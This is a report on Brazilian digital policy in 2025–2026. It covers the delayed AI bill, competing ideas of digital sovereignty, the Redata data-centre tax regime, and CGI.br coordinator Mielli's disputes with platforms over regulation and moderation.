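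Motta postponed the vote in June 2026, saying the text was still being drafted and needed to be discussed with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). An agreement would save time, because the bill has to go back to the Senate if the deputies change it. Later that month, Ribeiro ruled out adding the data-centre incentives to the bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). This removed the link with Redata that had led the committee's staff to expect a quick vote.

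By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still rapporteur on 25 August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

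On 3 December the deputies passed a different bill, on competition in digital markets, and sent it to the Senate, according to *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* (Câmara dos Deputados). No report of a Chamber vote on the AI bill had appeared by 5 December.

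## Digital sovereignty and the dispute with large technology companies

Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to understand, build, run and regulate the digital technology it depends on. In Brazil, supporters use the idea to justify both the AI plan's spending on public computers and the campaign for a law on social networks. Brazil depends on foreign chips, cloud services, AI models and platforms, and supporters argue that foreign companies and governments could use this dependence to harm the country. They therefore want Brazil to have its own computing power, data and Portuguese-language models, and laws it can enforce against companies based abroad.

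Mielli has spoken mainly about the platforms and the laws. The fullest source for the rest of the argument is a discussion paper that MCTI and the research centre CGEE commissioned.

### From dependence to remedy

*Soberania Digital no Brasil*, published in May 2026, is by Belli, a researcher at the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio de Janeiro. According to a disclaimer, he alone is responsible for its opinions, and Mielli is not on the list of ministry staff who worked on it. The paper is not official policy, but the government is clearly sympathetic to Belli's work, since two ministers, Luciana Santos and Esther Dweck, introduce a related book, *Soberania Digital e Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Belli, Gaspar and colleagues, 2026).

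Belli traces Brazil's dependence through the supply chain. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, South Korea makes memory, American companies lead in cloud computing, and European companies control the machines that print circuits onto chips. Brazil imports its servers and chips, and most of its cybersecurity tools come from abroad. *Soberania digital do Brasil em risco* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 63% of the world cloud market. The federal government uses Amazon, Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Huawei, and its contracts don't always make clear who controls the technology or can see strategic information, as Capital Digital's *Soberania digital* reported in November 2026.

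Belli describes harms such as rising costs, interrupted services and foreign laws that apply to data about Brazilians. He also uses the concept of weaponised interdependence, in which a country that hosts an important part of a global network can spy on what passes through it or cut others off. The dependence is easy to document, but the harm is harder to measure because the worst of it is a future risk.

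As a remedy, Belli proposes a "Brazilian digital stack" with six layers: data, AI models, computers, connectivity, minerals and energy, and the skills and governance that the others need. He thinks law alone would fail. The European Union has strong rules on data and AI but still depends on foreign infrastructure. Brazil also lacks a central authority to coordinate the work. Görgen and Cravo (2026), in *Soberania digital*, argue that Lula's re-election in October is an opportunity to create a system that can carry out the whole digital agenda.

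In September 2025, Mielli told the committee that Brazil needed consistent progress in building its digital sovereignty, according to the minutes (CGI.br, 2025). At the same meeting, she announced that MCTI would offer R$100 million under the AI plan for tools to protect children online. The funding call would favour affordable Brazilian products that collect as little data as possible. No statement by Mielli on imported chips, foreign clouds or Portuguese-language models was found, though she may well have made one.

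Mielli returned to the subject in February 2026 as the ministry's special adviser, arguing that the government must at first provide the technology to protect children because platforms don't offer enough protection (Santiago (2026), in *Brazil needs its own solutions to shield teens online, official says*). This is the clearest case of her wanting Brazil to build an alternative as well as regulate what foreign companies provide.

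### Rival meanings of sovereignty

Some supporters of digital sovereignty want the state to control data and infrastructure, while others want communities and users to have control, including over what the state does with their data. Belli defines digital sovereignty as the capacity to understand, develop and effectively regulate technology, and says it does not require self-sufficiency.

The committee set up an advisory group on emerging technologies, sovereignty and innovation in February 2026, and its members soon ran into this problem. The group has 16 outside members, four each from government, business, research and civil society. Rodolfo Avelino, who holds a third-sector seat on the committee, coordinates the group. According to Insper's *Câmara temática do CGI.br amplia debate sobre soberania digital* (2026), Avelino finds that government representatives tend to think of the state's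 legal relations with its suppliers. Researchers and social organisations think more about mastering technology and data, and businesses add competitiveness and access to world markets.

In July the group had no shared definition and wasn't sure it could agree on one. It planned a workshop for September and a technical publication by the end of the year.

The community version of digital sovereignty appears in *Critical Internet Governance* (Veloso, Wesley and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 collection of essays that the committee supported. One essay presents community control of data as a tool for indigenous self-determination in Oaxaca, Mexico. Avelino and another committee member, Rafael Evangelista, are among the contributors. From this point of view, a government cloud might only move control from an American company to a Brazilian ministry, leaving the people whose data it holds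 no better off.

Mielli's statements fit Belli's definition best. She wants Brazilian tools and a regulator that can supervise companies, which correspond to the capacities to build and to regulate in his definition. She also shares some concerns with the community camp. She warned the committee that governments often use cybersecurity to justify mass surveillance, and she wants broad public participation in making platform rules. But none of her statements found for this report calls for communities to own or run infrastructure.

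Mielli has also opposed some state powers over the network. While Congress was finishing the ECA Digital, the child-protection law, a deputy added provisions on blocking content at traffic exchange points, where networks connect. Mielli told the committee that MCTI had asked for a veto, partly because such blocks were impractical and could interrupt service for people unconnected to the case. She also objected to moving internet governance to the telecoms regulator. Press reports presented this as a fight between the committee and the regulator, and she faced personal attacks in the Chamber of Deputies. She replied that she had acted for the ministry and that neither body had opposed fighting child abuse.

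### Redata and foreign data centres

These differences in meaning matter for Redata, the special tax regime for data centres. The government created it in September 2025 through Provisional Measure 1.318, which took effect immediately but needed approval from Congress to last. It suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment: PIS and Cofins (which fund social programmes), the tax on industrial products, and import duty on goods with no Brazilian equivalent.

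In return, companies generally had to offer 10% of their capacity to the Brazilian market and invest 2% of the value of the equipment in research in Brazil. They also had to use clean or renewable energy and stay within a limit on water use.

The measure expired on 25 February 2026. By June the incentives were in a separate bill, and the AI bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was asking for it to have priority.

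Supporters can argue that cheaper equipment should lower Brazil's data-processing costs, which Kaufman describes as the highest in the world. A data centre in Brazil is also easier for Brazilian courts and inspectors to reach than one in Virginia.

The objection is that data centres located in Brazil can still belong to foreign companies. Sixteen companies control 69% of the data centres in Brazil, and 14 of them are multinationals. Blogs Unicamp's *Soberania digital em xeque* (2026) presents the tax regime as part of a wider controversy over sovereignty. Avelino's group wants Brazil to judge data centres by their effects on security, the environment and national autonomy as well as by the investment they bring.

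Both sides are partly right, but they are talking about different kinds of control. A foreign-owned centre gives Brazil more legal power over the building and the company's local staff, but not control of the chips or the software, and the owner may still have to obey orders from its home government. The 10% condition would guarantee Brazilian customers some capacity, but the company would set the price.

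The committee discussed Redata in January 2026, when the government and Ribeiro were trying to attach it to the AI bill. Cristiane Rauen, who represents the development ministry, asked whether the committee supported combining them. Her ministry thought this would delay both proposals. Henrique Faulhaber, a business representative, agreed that Congress should vote on them separately, because AI regulation was more complex and needed more time. Bia Barbosa, a third-sector representative, wanted the committee's note to leave Redata out because the decision was not the committee's to make.

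According to CGI.br's minutes, Mielli also wanted to leave it out, but her reason was that nobody knew whether Ribeiro would include it in his text. Her view on what belonged in the note doesn't show whether she supports the tax breaks or thinks that foreign data centres add to sovereignty.

### Mielli's disputes with the platforms

Mielli's longest-running dispute concerns PL 2630/2020, known as the fake news bill, which would have set responsibilities for platforms. In early May 2023, Google put a link on its Brazilian search page warning that the bill could increase confusion about what was true and false. Evangelical deputies feared that the bill would restrict them on social networks. On 9 May, Congresso em Foco reported that Mielli considered their fear unfounded.

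The bill never reached a final vote. In 2024 Arthur Lira, then president of the Chamber, handed the subject to a new working group. Mielli later criticised this decision for restarting a debate that had lasted four years and included hundreds of contributions from experts. She thought the existing text should at least have been the starting point.

She made that criticism at a hearing that Brazil's Attorney General's office called in response to policy changes at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking partnerships, starting in the United States, and relax its rules on hateful conduct. He presented this as a return to free expression and complained that Latin American countries had secret courts that could order companies to remove content quietly.

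Speaking for the committee, Mielli called the changes "a setback in confronting disinformation, hate speech" and content that could endanger lives, Congresso em Foco reported on 22 January. She said that looser moderation could increase disinformation about health and elections, and so put countries' sovereignty at risk. By this reasoning, a platform can weaken a country by damaging its public debate, even if nobody cuts off a service or steals data.

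According to Congresso em Foco, Miguel Matos, who chairs Congress's advisory council on communication, said Meta had told the Attorney General's office that the end of fact-checking would apply only in the United States for now. Meta's answer weakens the claim of immediate harm to fact-checking in Brazil, but it doesn't address Mielli's criticism of the rules on hateful conduct. Her warning that disinformation would increase was a prediction, and the report of the hearing cites no measurements to support it.

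Mielli also argues more generally that platforms should have greater legal responsibility. Under the Marco Civil, a provider was normally liable for what users posted only if it ignored a court order. According to Fundação FHC's *Regulation of Social Media Platforms and the Marco Civil da Internet*, a page about an undated podcast, Mielli said this model made less sense for social networks now that they were more than "neutral intermediaries". Social networks store users' posts, but they also choose what to recommend to millions of people.

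AI-generated content in the 2026 elections was another concern. In January, two committee members wanted CGI.br to take part in the electoral court's work on AI in campaigns. One of them, Evangelista, cited accounts of people making money from mass-produced political content. Mielli told members the deadlines for contributions to the court's hearings. The minutes record no proposal from her on election rules for AI, though she wanted the AI bill to define deepfakes.

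Mielli gave a fuller view after the elections in *Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil* (Jeronymo, 2026), an Agência Brasil story of 4 December that still calls her the committee's coordinator. The electoral court had rules for platforms during the campaign, but Mielli said that Brazil had no comprehensive law with practical means of enforcement. She argued that it was much harder to make companies follow the rules without a regulator. She also thought that people's relationship with platforms had to change, which would take time.

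The committee goes further, recommending an investigation into whether platforms treated candidates unequally in 2026 and into other kinds of interference, such as paid promotion of anti-democratic content and mass messaging. The story gives no evidence that any platform favoured a candidate.

### The Supreme Court and US pressure

In June 2025, while Congress delayed, the Supreme Court found the Marco Civil's court-order requirement partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable if they leave illegal content up after someone notifies them, though a court order is still necessary for offences such as defamation.

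The committee had taken an active part in the debates on the case, according to CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre os Decretos nos. 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* (2026). The note responded to two decrees of 21 May 2026 that set out how the Marco Civil should work in practice. The committee had also developed a typology of providers to distinguish services with different functions. Its working group on platforms agreed in 2025 that liability should depend on how far a company interferes with other people's content, which is close to Mielli's argument about neutral intermediaries.

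On 10 June 2026, the court was due to finish hearing appeals about its ruling. Coutinho (2026) reports in *STF deve dar sinalização final sobre Marco Civil* that the government, ANPD and some academics were by then calling for supervision of the platforms. Court rulings can decide who pays for harm, but they are a poor way to check how a recommendation system works from month to month.

Mielli attributes the courts' role to inaction by Congress. In December 2026 she said that the Supreme Court and the electoral court had been filling the gap left by the lack of a comprehensive law. Cesarino and Arruda (2025), in *Da regulação de plataformas à soberania digital*, argue that events overtook the campaign for platform regulation and that the debate has moved towards digital sovereignty. Mielli still wants the law and links the two issues by presenting weak control over platforms as a threat to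 sovereignty.

The dispute also became part of trade policy. In July 2025 Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly citing Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. The US trade representative then opened an investigation that covered Brazil's rules on digital trade and electronic payments. Supporters of digital sovereignty can cite this as evidence that another government will use economic pressure against Brazilian digital rules. But Brazilian cloud services and AI models would not have prevented the tariffs.

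In January 2026, Mielli told the committee that international events would be a challenge for it that year. The minutes don't record which events she meant, so her remark can't be taken as a response to the tariffs.

### Cost, chips, trade and speech

Brazil would struggle to match the spending of the largest technology companies. Even the EU's chip programme is too small to change Europe's position in the hardware market, according to Belli. He proposes using open software, sharing infrastructure and making the government a reliable first customer. He points out that American public contracts helped domestic cloud companies grow. This shows that government purchasing can work, but the US government has far more to spend than Brazil's.

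Switzerland is a more useful comparison. Its public research institutions built an open, multilingual language model, which shows that a smaller country can produce one. Belli notes, however, that only government laboratories and large companies use it. The Swiss example supports spending on specialised Portuguese-language models, but it gives no reason to expect that people will choose them over the leading commercial ones.

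A public supercomputer would still depend on foreign chips. Serpro, the federal data-processing company, is preparing a Brazilian cloud that may also continue to use foreign technology (Queiroz (2026), in *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA*). Serpro's plan for a "sovereign" AI platform relies on a partnership with the Brazilian arm of MeetKai, an American company. On 2 December 2026 the federal audit court let the deal go ahead while it continued to investigate a competitor's complaint (Queiroz (2026), in *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana*).

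Belli and Avelino reply that sovereignty means having choices, and that Brazil can still buy from abroad. With this definition, they can answer the charge that sovereignty is impossible, but it also becomes easier to claim that Brazil has achieved it. A better practical argument is that a computer Brazil owns would keep working if its supplier stopped selling, while a foreign cloud company could cut off its service much sooner than an owned computer would stop working. Brazil would still need spare parts and, eventually, new chips.

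Silveira and Xiong (2025), in *Índice de soberania digital*, find Brazil's position fragile and propose cooperation with China. Adding Chinese suppliers would give Brazil more bargaining power with American ones, but simply replacing American companies with Chinese ones would leave it just as dependent.

Belli (2024) advises governments to avoid protectionist impulses and keep cooperating with other countries. In his 2026 paper, however, he wants public purchasing to support Brazilian industry and cites American "buy national" rules as a successful example. The ministry's R$100 million call also favours Brazilian products. Such preferences can help new companies to start, but they can also leave public bodies paying more for worse technology. The American example shows that rich countries do the same thing, but it can't show that Brazil would gain from it. Redata, by contrast, makes foreign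 equipment cheaper.

At a congressional hearing on social media regulation on 14 September 2026, some experts supported measures against hate speech and disinformation, while others warned of excessive restrictions (Senado Notícias, *Regulação das redes sociais divide especialistas em audiência no Senado*, 2026). Three days later, the committee published its 46 guidelines on social networks. Borges describes them as an attempt to secure transparency and freedom of expression (*Guia para regulação das redes sociais*, 2026).

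An earlier draft of the guidelines required platforms to tell users when they removed a post, have a person review the decision, and explain how moderation worked. The working group failed to agree on special liability for particular categories of illegal content because it was wary of writing a list of banned content into the guidelines. These safeguards answer part of the objection, but Brazil has never tested them together under a general platform law.

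Mielli's remark about the gap in the law is a better reply, and it rests on evidence. Brazilian courts already order platforms to remove content, so rejecting a law wouldn't keep the state out of online speech. A law could set limits and allow appeals, which might protect users better than case-by-case rulings. It could also give a regulator power over terms as vague as "anti-democratic content". Whether a law would be safer depends on who defines such terms and how independent the regulator is from the government.
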